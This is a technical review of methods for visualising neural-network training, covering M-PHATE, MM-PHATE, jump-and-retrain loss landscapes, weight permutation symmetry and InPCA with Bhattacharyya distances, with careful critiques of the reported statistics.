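| Method | Kernel | Within epochs, k = 10 | Within epochs, k = 40 | Across epochs, k = 10 | Across epochs, k = 40 | Correlation with change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | multislice | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Diffusion map | multislice | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
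| Isomap | multislice | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| t-SNE | multislice | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| PHATE | standard | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Diffusion map | standard | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Isomap | standard | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| t-SNE | standard | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.04 |

The within-epoch scores are easier to judge when compared with chance. Each unit has 191 possible neighbours, so a random arrangement would preserve about 5 percent of them at $k=10$ and 21 percent at $k=40$. The standard methods score little or no better than that. M-PHATE does about five times better than chance at $k=10$, but it still fails to preserve roughly seven of every ten neighbours, so two units that are next to each other in the picture may not be alike.

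Across epochs, standard t-SNE slightly beats M-PHATE, with 0.96 against 0.95 at $k=10$ and 0.94 against 0.93 at $k=40$. Standard t-SNE has no information about which points belong to the same unit, so each unit's path must already be very clear in the activations. M-PHATE's advantage is that it preserves both these paths and some of the grouping within epochs. Standard t-SNE ran with its default settings, and a reviewer wondered whether tuning would have improved it.

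The correlation of 0.81 with the change in loss is harder to interpret. Both the units and the loss change quickly at first and slowly later, so any picture that shows this slowdown should correlate fairly well with the change in loss. Gigante and colleagues don't report the same correlation for the original activations, so we can't tell whether the picture matches the network's real changes of speed or exaggerates them.

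### Networks that learn one task after another

Networks that learn several tasks in turn often get worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Gigante and colleagues studied it with Split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units to tell the digits in each pair apart, spending four epochs on one pair before moving to the next. They recorded its activations every 50 batches (a batch is the small group of images used for each weight update).

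In the first of three scenarios, task learning, each pair of digits has its own output layer, so the network only has to choose between two digits. In the second, domain learning, all the pairs share one two-way output. In the third and hardest, class learning, the network has ten outputs and has to pick the right digit without being told which pair it belongs to.

They also used three training schemes. Adagrad and Adam are common algorithms for adjusting weights, and rehearsal uses Adam but fills half of each batch with examples saved from earlier tasks.

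In the M-PHATE plots, the hidden units of networks trained with Adam often regroup abruptly when the task changes. Gigante and colleagues call this structural collapse and associate it with forgetting. But a reviewer could not tell from the plots which training scheme did better, and asked for a numerical measure.

The number they added is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely two groupings of the same items agree. It is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. They clustered the units in the picture before and after each change of task, then averaged the index over the four changes, six choices for the number of clusters and 20 random seeds. Each cell below gives the final validation loss, averaged over all five tasks, followed by this index.

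| Scenario | Rehearsal | Adagrad | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.047 / 0.741 | 0.104 / 0.772 | 0.042 / 0.716 |
| Domain | 0.709 / 0.719 | 0.462 / 0.768 | 1.062 / 0.740 |
| Class | 2.904 / 0.614 | 1.884 / 0.632 | 4.156 / 0.466 |

Gigante and colleagues describe the correlation between stability and loss as strongly negative but print it as 0.94. The nine pairs in their table give a Pearson correlation of about −0.95, so they seem to have left out a minus sign. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is weaker at −0.68.

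Nearly all of the relationship comes from class learning, which has the three highest losses and the three least stable groupings. The Pearson correlation across the other six pairs is about −0.12. Task learning reverses the predicted order, since Adam has the lowest loss and the least stable groups, while Adagrad has the highest loss and the most stable. Only class learning shows the expected order among its three schemes.

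The losses are also on different scales. Guessing evenly between two digits gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while guessing evenly among ten gives $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Class learning would therefore tend to have higher losses than the other two scenarios even if the networks forgot the same amount in all three. A fairer test would compare many networks within one scenario.

Another possible explanation is the training schemes. Adagrad has the most stable groups in all three scenarios. Its learning rate was ten times Adam's, but the rates are not directly comparable because the two algorithms scale their steps differently. The index may partly measure how far each algorithm moves the units, whether or not that movement damages what the network learned earlier.

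Gigante and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and reported a correlation of 0.86, again without a minus sign. This makes a general difference between easy and hard scenarios more credible, but it doesn't show that the index can be used to pick the better of two networks on the same problem.

The pictures suggest where in the network to look. Each task covers 16 snapshots, and the second hidden layer changes mostly during the first two or three, while the first layer keeps changing throughout. A validation loss curve could not show this difference between layers, although measuring the activations directly could.

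### Does spread reveal memorisation?

A network can do well on its training data by learning patterns that also hold for new images, or by memorising individual examples. To compare the two, Gigante and colleagues trained eight networks, each with three layers of 128 units, for 300 epochs. One was an ordinary MNIST classifier. Four others penalised large weights or large activations, using either the L1 or the L2 form of the penalty. Another used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. The last two had nothing general to learn, because one trained on digits with random labels and the other on images of random pixels.

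They defined memorisation error as the gap between training and validation loss. They measured spread by summing the variance of the units' positions in the M-PHATE plot at each epoch. They did this once with validation images as the input to M-PHATE and once with training images only.

| Network | Memorisation error, validation images | Spread, validation images | Memorisation error, training images | Spread, training images |
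|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.09 | 382 | −0.09 | 59 |
| L1 on weights | 0.02 | 141 | 0.02 | 77 |
| L2 on weights | 0.03 | 50 | 0.04 | 35 |
| Ordinary | 0.04 | 46 | 0.05 | 28 |
| L1 on activations | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| L2 on activations | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Random labels | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Random pixels | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

The rank correlation between memorisation error and spread is −0.98 with validation images and −0.95 with training images. On CIFAR-10 it is −0.97. Without the two random networks, the other six in the first experiment still rank in exactly the opposite order on error and spread.

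Eight networks are still very few, and these fall into two clumps. In the first experiment, four have spreads of 46 or more and four have spreads below 0.5. If the order within each clump were random, this split would give a rank correlation of about −0.76 on average. The rest of the correlation depends on small differences, such as those between errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04.

Those differences may not be stable. Memorisation error does not depend on which images M-PHATE uses, yet five of the eight values differ between the two experiments, which suggests that Gigante and colleagues retrained the networks. These changes of 0.01 or 0.02 are about as large as the gaps between neighbouring networks in the ranking. The spread changes much more, falling from 382 to 59 for dropout. The results support a difference between the two clumps, but a finer ranking would need several runs of each network.

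It is also unclear how much the random-label network had memorised. Its training labels contained no information about the real digits, so its validation loss should be at least about $\ln 10$, or 2.30. With a gap of 0.15, its training loss would be about 2.15 or higher, barely better than guessing. If it had memorised its labels, the training loss would be near zero and the gap at least 2.3. Even if the reported gaps are differences in accuracy, the network would have got only about a quarter of its training labels right. In this case, low spread may therefore mean that the network had learned little. The random-pixel network had memorised more and had the lowest spread of all, but it is only one network.

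### What spread measures

Gigante and colleagues attribute the low spread to how a network memorises random labels. It has to pick up on tiny differences between images of the same digit, so most units respond to very few images and their activations look alike. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the mostly black backgrounds of MNIST images might cause the silent units. The result for random pixels suggests that low spread does not require black backgrounds.

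The z-scores make this explanation less convincing. Suppose two units each respond to only one image out of 100, and to different ones. Both are silent on the other 98 images, but their correlation is −0.01, about the same as for two unrelated units. They would be far apart in the table M-PHATE starts from.

Even dissimilar units could end up close together in the picture because of the adaptive kernel. If every pair of units in an epoch is equally far apart, each unit's kernel width equals that distance, and every similarity is $e^{-1}$. Whether the units are nearly identical or completely unrelated, the random walk soon spreads over all of them, and M-PHATE draws a tight clump. A large spread requires groups with gaps between them, so spread seems to measure how clearly the units form groups rather than how different they are. Measuring the correlations between units directly would show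 whether the low spread in the memorising networks comes from nearly identical units or unrelated ones.

Dropout had the largest spread in the first experiment. It is usually thought to help because it trains many smaller networks inside one and combines their outputs. Gigante and colleagues suggest a more mechanical explanation, in which units that are switched off miss some of the training signals that others receive, so the units develop in different directions and the network relies less on small differences between training images. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the dropout rate or comparing the signals that reach each unit. With training images only, the L1 penalty on weights gave a larger spread than dropout.

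They also present the training-image result as a way to judge generalisation without validation data. To use it that way, a researcher would need to know what counts as a high or low spread, and the sixfold change for dropout shows that the scale is not fixed. At present the measure can at best rank networks that went through the same procedure.

### Later uses

More spread does not always go with better generalisation. In *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) extended the method to recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. As one network began to overfit, improving on the training data but not on new data, its units became more dispersed at early input steps. In another, the units became less dispersed at late steps while validation performance improved. The paper measured dispersion as entropy rather than summed variance, so the results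 don't directly contradict the 2019 table, but they do count against a general link between spread and better generalisation.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) applies the multislice kernel to 48 small MNIST classifiers, with three random seeds for each setting. Mishne also worked on the original M-PHATE. Each point in the embedding is a test image at one epoch instead of a hidden unit. Most of the networks had trained on images with small, deliberate changes that cause mistakes, and the researchers measured how far such changes move an image in the embedding.

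Ismalej and colleagues argue that raw distances are not comparable across networks, so they divide each network's average movement by the median distance between its unaltered images. The 2019 measure of spread is not corrected this way, although it compares eight separately drawn pictures. Ismalej and colleagues also found movement in the second hidden layer hard to follow from epoch to epoch, even with only 50 epochs.

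Both later studies apply the kernel to new problems rather than repeat the 2019 experiments, and nobody else seems to have published a replication. The original networks were also small, with at most 800 hidden units. Larger networks are harder to embed because the kernel compares every pair of units within each epoch. A network with 100,000 hidden units would need ten billion entries per checkpoint, not counting links across time. Ismalej and colleagues' classifiers had only 192 hidden units each, yet the embeddings took 35 minutes to compute, compared with 26 minutes for training.

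## What changes when weights or recurrent states are embedded instead?

M-PHATE gives each hidden unit one point per epoch. A recurrent network needs more points, because it reads its input in steps and each unit has a new activation at every step. Maps of weights reduce the whole network to one point per checkpoint. They take much less computation, but it is less clear what a distance between two sets of weights means.

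### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step and passes its hidden state, the list of its units' current activations, to the next step. For Multiway Multislice PHATE (MM-PHATE), Xie and colleagues recorded these activations in a table indexed by epoch, time step, unit and input sequence. Each point in the map represents one unit at one time step of one epoch, using the unit's z-scored activations across the input sequences as features.

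As in the kernel of Gigante and colleagues, each unit is linked to itself at all other moments and to other units only at the same moment. Here a moment is one time step of one epoch. For example, unit 3 at step 10 of epoch 5 is linked directly to unit 7 at that moment and to itself at step 90 of epoch 150, but not to unit 7 at step 11.

The main test used Area2Bump, 193 recordings from a touch-related brain area in macaques as they reached. Xie and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, to identify the direction of the reach. Even this small network produces 2.4 million points from 20 units, 600 time steps and 200 epochs. They kept 100 time steps and about a third of the epochs, which left fewer than 130,000 points.

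The network reached 74 percent validation accuracy. In the map, the units' spread barely changed before epoch 30. Between epochs 30 and 50 it fell at early time steps and rose at late ones, while accuracy began to climb. The spread at late steps peaked near epoch 90, when validation accuracy levelled off and the gap between training and validation loss widened.

Xie and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict the reach direction from the hidden states. On test data, accuracy from the late steps rose steadily and then held, while accuracy from the early steps peaked around epochs 50 to 60 and then fell. This is the best evidence that the map shows something real, because the classifiers don't use the map. The early steps still mattered, since the network did much worse with only the late part of each sequence than with all of it.

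The second data set contains smartphone motion recordings from 30 people doing six everyday activities. A 30-unit LSTM trained on them reached 84 percent accuracy after 1,000 epochs. Around epoch 7, just as accuracy rose sharply, the units began to move through the map in the opposite direction during a sequence.

On the monkey data, MM-PHATE preserved 62 percent of each unit's five nearest neighbours within a time step, compared with 44 percent for t-SNE and 42 percent for PCA. Each unit has only 19 possible neighbours, so chance alone would preserve 26 percent. Isomap and UMAP both preserved 29 percent, little better than chance.

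Xie and colleagues also simulated units driven by a system that starts at rest and begins to oscillate. MM-PHATE showed the onset of oscillation clearly, while PCA and t-SNE mostly showed the oscillations growing. But MM-PHATE z-scores the activations, which removes differences in their scale, while the PCA and t-SNE runs only subtracted the mean. Some of MM-PHATE's advantage may come from the z-scoring.

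In one control, two groups of units followed exactly the same underlying motion, but the researchers smoothly distorted one group's coordinates before computing its activations. MM-PHATE still separated the groups, so a gap between groups in its embedding doesn't prove that they follow different dynamics.

### Jump and retrain

The loss landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of a network's weights. To view it, researchers often compute the loss along a line or plane through a trained network's weights. Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, object that such a slice leaves out thousands or millions of other directions. It is also straight, whereas regions of low loss can curve, so the loss may rise along the slice even where training could have continued along a curved path of low loss.

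Their alternative, jump and retrain, uses the training algorithm to explore. They start from trained weights $\theta_o$ and jump to

$$\theta_o + c\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is a random direction, scaled to suit the sizes of the network's own weights, and $c$ is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They then retrain the network for 40 or 50 epochs with its original optimiser, saving the weights and the loss after each. Four directions, four jump sizes and 40 epochs give 640 points around one trained network.

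PHATE embeds these points with one change, which is to measure the distance between two weight vectors by their angle:

$$d(\theta,\theta') = 1 - \frac{\theta\cdot\theta'}{\|\theta\|\,\|\theta'\|}.$$

This cosine distance ignores length, so doubling every weight would not move a network on the map.

Horoi and colleagues trained 108 wide ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in depth, width, batch size, weight decay (which shrinks all the weights at each update) and whether the training images were randomly flipped and cropped. Test accuracy was about 95 percent with both weight decay and flipped and cropped images, and about 85 percent with neither.

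Retraining runs around a network that generalised well went straight back to the centre, so the map looked like a star. Runs around a network that generalised badly started near the middle, drifted outwards and only sometimes returned. Runs around a network trained on random labels drifted outwards in a similar way after small jumps, but came back with some sideways movement after larger ones.

Horoi and colleagues conclude that a good minimum attracts nearby networks, but weight decay is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern. The good networks were trained with weight decay, and retraining them with the original optimiser would apply it again. Weight decay shrinks any weight that the loss does not constrain, including whatever the random jump added. Without it, the part of a jump that does not raise the loss can remain. Retraining the good and bad networks with the same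 optimiser settings would show how much of the star pattern comes from the loss landscape.

### Counting the dips

To put a number on these shapes, Horoi and colleagues connect each sampled point to its 20 nearest neighbours by PHATE's potential distance and label it with its loss. They then raise a loss threshold from the bottom and keep only the points below it. A new group of connected points appears when the threshold reaches the bottom of a separate dip, and disappears when it merges with a deeper one. If a group appears at loss $c_i$ and disappears at $d_i$, the total persistence is

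$$\sum_i (d_i-c_i)^2.$$

Suppose two dips have lowest losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and the lowest path between them reaches a loss of 0.7. The shallower dip adds $(0.7-0.3)^2 = 0.16$ to the total, while a dip 0.05 deep would add 0.0025. The same procedure tracks loops as well as separate groups. It uses the distances from which the plot is made, so the final reduction to two dimensions can't distort the result.

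Across the 108 networks, higher total persistence tended to go with higher test loss, and the networks with the strongest weight decay had relatively low persistence. Weight decay may confound this relationship too, since it affects both the test loss and the retraining.

In a separate test, Horoi and colleagues sorted the networks into five classes by test loss and trained 11 simple classifiers to predict each network's class and training settings from the sampled losses and accuracies. They compared jump and retrain with two ways of sampling without retraining. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy in percent, with standard errors.

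| Sampling method | Test-loss class | Weight decay | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Three-dimensional grid | 30.1 ± 2.7 | 51.1 ± 2.9 | 62.3 ± 5.1 |
| Random directions | 31.8 ± 4.0 | 55.7 ± 3.9 | 67.6 ± 5.2 |
| Jump and retrain | 39.2 ± 4.3 | 58.2 ± 3.6 | 72.1 ± 5.4 |

Jump-and-retrain sampling did best each time, but its lead over random directions in predicting weight decay is smaller than the standard errors. It also has an unfair advantage because retraining reuses the settings that the classifiers have to predict. The classifiers did not use PHATE coordinates, so the result supports the sampling method but not the PHATE map.

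### A training run as one number per epoch

Jiménez-González and colleagues used classical MDS to reduce each epoch's weights to a single coordinate. To do this, they treated their digit classifier as a temporal network, a graph whose links change over time, with neurons as nodes and weights as link strengths.

They mainly wanted to know whether this coordinate would still show sensitivity to tiny changes at the start of training. They took 50 random initialisations and trained five slightly altered copies of each. At a learning rate of 10, the gap between the coordinates of an original and its copy grew exponentially for about 30 epochs. The rate of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is a sign of chaos. The exponent depended on the learning rate in much the same way whether they computed it from the single coordinate or from all 50,000 or so weights. In the full weights,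 nearly every initialisation became sensitive at a learning rate of about 7.5, where the networks also needed the fewest epochs to reach 90 percent accuracy.

They also estimated how long an original and its copy stay related, by finding when the gap between them stops growing exponentially. This estimate correlated at 0.69 with one based on test accuracy. They attribute the mismatch to the accuracy measure, since networks with very different weights can be equally accurate. That may be right, but it leaves their estimate without a good independent check.

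The coordinate does not correspond one-to-one with the loss, and two networks with the same value can have very different weights. This weakens their last result. They trained 250 altered copies from each of ten initialisations and compared the gaps between neighbouring final values of the coordinate. After rescaling, the gaps had about the same distribution in all ten groups, which they take as evidence of a nearly universal arrangement of minima. But networks with neighbouring values can be far apart in 50,000 dimensions, so the common distribution may come from the projection.

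Every update in these runs used the entire training set. Ordinary training uses small random batches, which can also make two copies diverge. Jiménez-González and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Same function, different weights

Both of these weight-based methods assume that distances between weights are meaningful, but renumbering a layer's hidden units changes the weights without changing the function the network computes. For example, a network with one input, two hidden units and one output might have incoming weights 1 and 5 and outgoing weights 2 and 4, which gives the weight list (1, 5, 2, 4). Swapping the hidden units gives (5, 1, 4, 2), which computes the same function but is a Euclidean distance of 6.3 away. Changing the first outgoing weight from 2 to 3 alters the function but moves the network by only 1. Cosine distance has the same problem, at 0.43 for the swap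 and 0.01 for the changed weight.

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, write the general rule as

$$W_i' = P_i W_i P_{i-1}^T, \qquad b_i' = P_i b_i,$$

where $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and biases of layer $i$, and $P_i$ is a matrix that reorders its units. A layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ equivalent orderings.

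This does little harm to the maps of Horoi and colleagues, because every point in a map derives from the same trained network and each unit keeps its number. The altered network copies used by Jiménez-González and colleagues also share their numbering from the start, but networks from independent runs do not.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether renumbering units can fix this. They trained two VGG-16 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, the error rose by about 70 percentage points. They then renumbered the second network's units to match the first's at the end of training, and applied the same renumbering to all its earlier checkpoints. This reduced the increase to between 3 and 8 points throughout training.

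A single renumbering can therefore line up two whole training trajectories, but it has to come from late in training, because matching the weights of checkpoints failed before about epoch 80. Aligning three networks is also harder than aligning two. When Sharma and colleagues matched two networks to a third, the two lined up with each other less well than when matched directly, although wider networks did better. A joint map of many runs would need this kind of common numbering.

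Matched weights may still be a poor guide to what matters. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, matched their hidden units across ten random seeds, and used the weights to divide the timeline into phases. The phases corresponded more closely to changes in the mix of labels than to distances between the weights.

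### Weight drift in language models

Even within one run, where the numbering is fixed, weights can change a lot with little effect on the model's outputs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) measured how the weights, and the probabilities each model gave to 10,000 texts, changed between checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest model late in training, the fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in the number of steps between two checkpoints multiplies the squared weight distance by about 8, but the divergence between the outputs by only about 2.

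Kishino and colleagues point out that many weight settings give the same outputs, and their main example is permuted units. Gradual drift is unlikely to swap two units completely, so the weights seem more likely to move in directions that barely affect the output.

Their map of these runs uses t-SNE on the models' outputs. Nobody seems to have published a PHATE or diffusion map of a language model's checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (2025) charts the parameters of Pythia models during training as a graph of successive states. The paths fork only in two unusual runs of the 410-million-parameter model, which Kishino and colleagues excluded because of spikes in the loss. *Geometric Patterns of Meaning* (2026) applies PHATE to language models, including Qwen3-8B with about 8 billion parameters, but it maps the word representations of finished models. The largest network with a published PHATE map of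 its weights during training or retraining appears to be one of Horoi and colleagues' wide ResNets, with about 1.5 million weights.

### Comparing networks without their weights

In *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024) use PHATE on whole networks without matching their units. They run the same test images through each network and measure the distances between the images in one hidden layer. A Gaussian kernel turns these distances into a table of random-walk probabilities between images, and PHATE uses the difference between two networks' tables as the distance between the networks. Renumbering the units does not change the distances between images, and the table is the same size however wide the layer is.

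One study mapped three groups of 200 small image classifiers, one trained on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. The best networks were close together. Among the MNIST networks, the average distance between the ten most accurate was only 8 percent of the average for the whole group. This figure somewhat overstates how closely the best networks cluster, because a few very bad networks far from the rest would raise the overall average. The networks in each group also shared their initial weights and differed only in training settings such as the learning rate, so the experiment does not show whether good networks from different random starts would also be close together.

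## How can networks of different designs be placed in one space?

Mao and colleagues put networks of different designs in one space by using their predictions as coordinates. The space is easy to define, but it is harder to find a distance that still works in hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The distance they chose is not Euclidean, which complicates plotting the networks.

### Prediction space

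Take $N$ inputs, each belonging to one of $C$ classes. A network with weights $w$ gives input $n$ a probability $p_w^n(c)$ of being in class $c$. For fixed weights, the prediction for one input does not affect the prediction for another, so the probability of a whole list of labels $\vec y=(y_1,\ldots,y_N)$ is a product:

$$P_w(\vec y)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p_w^n(y_n).$$

Each checkpoint has one such $P_w$, so it is one point in prediction space. The $C$ probabilities for an input add up to 1, so only $C-1$ of them are free and the space has $N(C-1)$ dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that is 450,000 dimensions, regardless of how many weights the network has.

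Two points in this space serve as references. Ignorance, $P_0$, gives every class a probability of $1/C$ for every input. Truth, $P_*$, gives the correct class of every input a probability of 1. Networks usually start near ignorance, but Mao and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, could start at up to 0.91 times the distance from ignorance to truth. This happened because batch normalisation rescales activations using running averages, whose default starting values do not suit an untrained network. Running a few batches of images through the network before training fixed the problem.

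### Why the distance needs a logarithm

For one input, the overlap between the predictions of networks $u$ and $v$ is $\sum_c\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$. It is 1 if the predictions are identical and 0 if no class gets any probability from both networks. The overlap for the whole data set is the product of the overlaps for the $N$ inputs, and the Hellinger distance is

$$d_H=2\Big(1-\prod_n\sum_c\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}\Big).$$

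Suppose one pair of networks has an overlap of 0.99 on every input and another pair has 0.9. On a single input their distances are 0.02 and 0.2. On 1,000 inputs both distances are 2.00, because even $0.99^{1000}$ is only 0.00004. The Hellinger distance has saturated, so it no longer reflects how much more alike the first pair is.

Probability distributions that differ greatly from one another are generally hard to fit into an ordinary space with few dimensions. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities form a vector of length 1, so all distributions lie on a sphere, and those with no overlap are at right angles. Teoh, Quinn and colleagues (2019) point out in *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding* that $M$ distributions that are all easy to tell apart need about $M-1$ dimensions. A training run with 70 very different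 checkpoints would need about 69 axes, so a two-dimensional picture would lose most of the run's structure.

The Bhattacharyya distance per sample avoids saturation by taking the logarithm of the overlap and dividing by the number of inputs:

$$d_B(P_u,P_v)=-\frac1N\sum_n\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}.$$

The two pairs of networks are now 0.010 and 0.105 apart, whether there are ten inputs or a million. At truth the correct class has probability 1, so a network's distance from truth is half its cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The distance from ignorance to truth is $\tfrac12\ln C$ for $C$ classes, or 1.15 for ten.

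Quinn and colleagues reached the same formula, up to a constant factor, by imagining several independent copies of the data. More copies make two distributions easier to tell apart, until the Hellinger distance saturates. To avoid this, they divided the distance by the number of copies and let that number approach zero. For an overlap of 0.9, the quantity $(1-0.9^k)/k$ is 0.065 with $k=10$ copies, 0.100 with one and 0.1048 with a tenth of a copy. Its limit is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.1054. A tenth of a copy has no physical meaning, but physicists use the same trick to study disordered magnets, and here it gives a distance that statisticians already knew.

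Because of the logarithm, the distance between two networks is infinite if they are completely certain of different answers for even one image. Real networks only approach certainty, so the effect is usually small. In a two-class problem, if each network gives the other's answer a probability of one in a million, one such image adds 6.2 to the sum, or about 0.0001 to the average over 50,000 images.

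### From divergences to coordinates

InPCA starts with the table $D$ of Bhattacharyya distances between all pairs of $m$ models. It uses them where classical MDS would use squared distances, and centres the table in the same way, by subtracting the row and column means:

$$W=-\tfrac12\,LDL,\qquad L_{uv}=\delta_{uv}-\tfrac1m,$$

where $\delta_{uv}$ is 1 if $u=v$ and 0 otherwise. The next step is to split $W$ into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, $W=U\Lambda U^T$, and sort the eigenvalues by size, ignoring their signs. The coordinate of model $u$ on axis $k$ is

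$$X_{uk}=\sqrt{|\Lambda_k|}\;U_{uk}.$$

To recover the distance between two models, square their separation on each axis, add the squares for axes with positive eigenvalues and subtract those for axes with negative ones:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{sign}(\Lambda_k)\,(X_{uk}-X_{vk})^2=d_B(P_u,P_v).$$

This is exact if all the axes are kept, because the left side equals $W_{uu}+W_{vv}-2W_{uv}$, and the row and column means cancel, leaving $D_{uv}$. The argument holds for any symmetric table with zeros on its diagonal, so other divergences work too. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* gives the same recipe for a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

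Mathematicians have also kept the negative axes. *Multi-Dimensional Scaling on Groups* (2018) uses the same signed sum for spaces that are far from Euclidean, and *Neuc-MDS* (2024) argues that classical MDS misrepresents such data by dropping the negative eigenvalues. Physicists call the positive axes space-like and the negative ones time-like, because space and time have opposite signs in the Minkowski space of special relativity.

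### Three models and one input

Suppose three models classify a single input with two possible classes, and they give the correct class probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The first model represents ignorance and the third represents the truth. The overlap of the first two is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.9}+\sqrt{0.5\times0.1}=0.894$, so their divergence is $-\ln 0.894$, or 0.112. The divergence is 0.053 between the second and third models, and 0.347 between the first and third.

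Treated as squared distances, these values give lengths of 0.334, 0.230 and 0.589. The direct distance from ignorance to truth, 0.589, is longer than the total distance through the middle model, 0.564, so no triangle drawn on paper can have these sides. The eigenvalues of $W$ are about 0.175, 0 and −0.005, and the coordinates are as follows.

| Probability of the correct class | Positive axis | Negative axis |
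|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | −0.032 | −0.055 |
| 1 | −0.278 | 0.032 |

The first two models are 0.343 apart on the positive axis and 0.078 apart on the negative one. Squaring these distances and subtracting gives $0.118-0.006=0.112$, as expected. The negative axis is short, but without it the divergence between 0.9 and 1 would be 0.060 instead of 0.053, about 15 percent too large.

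### Far apart on the page, close in prediction space

A printed map shows both kinds of axis as ordinary directions, so distances on it can be misleading. Two dots 3 units apart on a positive axis and 3 units apart on a negative one look about 4.2 units apart, but their squared distance is $9-9=0$, which physicists call a light-like separation.

With Bhattacharyya distances, a signed sum of zero over all the axes means that two models make identical predictions, and such models land on the same point. Sums close to zero are common, though, and a plot omits most of the axes, so models with similar predictions can appear far apart. In the CIFAR-10 map, well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from truth although their true divergence from it is below 0.2. The signed sum over the three plotted axes is negative. A true divergence cannot be negative, so the omitted axes must make up the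 difference.

Mao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the map spreads out small differences between networks that have all nearly finished learning. But a visible gap on the map may therefore correspond to a tiny difference in predictions. Whether an axis is negative can also depend on how many models are embedded. When the team embedded only a few, the three largest eigenvalues were all positive.

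### What 76 percent explained stress means

Explained stress measures how much of the centred table $W$ the first $d$ axes keep:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\Lambda_k^2}{\sum_k\Lambda_k^2}}.$$

The first three axes of the CIFAR-10 map have an explained stress of 76 percent. Explained stress is one minus the square root of the remaining axes' share of the total squared eigenvalues, so that share is 0.24 squared, or about 6 percent. The 24 percent shortfall in explained stress is therefore not the percentage of variance that the map leaves out.

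Explained variance uses the eigenvalues without squaring them, and there is no fixed conversion between it and explained stress. With eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first two axes have 76 percent explained stress and 80 percent explained variance. With one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, the first axis has 90 percent explained stress but only 50 percent explained variance, because squaring leaves the many small eigenvalues with very little weight.

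A high percentage of explained variance doesn't guarantee a faithful map. When Mao and colleagues applied ordinary PCA to the same predictions, three axes explained 91 percent of the variance. Yet the PCA plot showed marked differences between designs whose training trajectories were close by Bhattacharyya distance. The shortest path from ignorance to truth was far from all the training runs in the full distance table, but it didn't look far from all of them in the plot.

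### Matching runs by progress

That shortest path, the geodesic, is also the basis of progress. For each input it follows an arc on the sphere of square-root probabilities:

$$\sqrt{p^{n,\alpha}}=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_0^n}+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p_*^n},\qquad \theta=\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt C}.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at ignorance to 1 at truth. With ten classes, the correct class has a probability of 66 percent for every image at the halfway point. This probability rises at the same rate for all images, so every model on the geodesic with $\alpha > 0$ ranks the correct class first and has zero error.

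A network's progress is the $\alpha$ of the nearest point on this path, where "nearest" means the smallest angle between the square-root vectors, averaged over the inputs:

$$s_w=\arg\min_{\alpha}\ \frac1N\sum_n\arccos\sum_c\sqrt{p_w^n(c)\,p^{n,\alpha}(c)}.$$

In the one-input example, all three models lie on the path, which is 45 degrees long. The model with probability 0.9 is 18.4 degrees from truth, so its progress is 0.59.

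Progress can differ from accuracy. Mao and colleagues show that a ten-class network that is certain of every answer can have a progress of 1 even if 68 percent of its answers are wrong. In their experiments, however, progress followed training error closely ($R^2=0.95$), and they think that matching checkpoints by training error would have led to similar conclusions.

To compare two runs, they estimate the predictions between saved checkpoints by following the geodesic from one checkpoint to the next. They then average the Bhattacharyya distance over equal values of progress:

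$$d_{\mathrm{traj}}(\tau_u,\tau_v)=\int_0^1 d_B\big(P_{u(s)},P_{v(s)}\big)\,ds.$$

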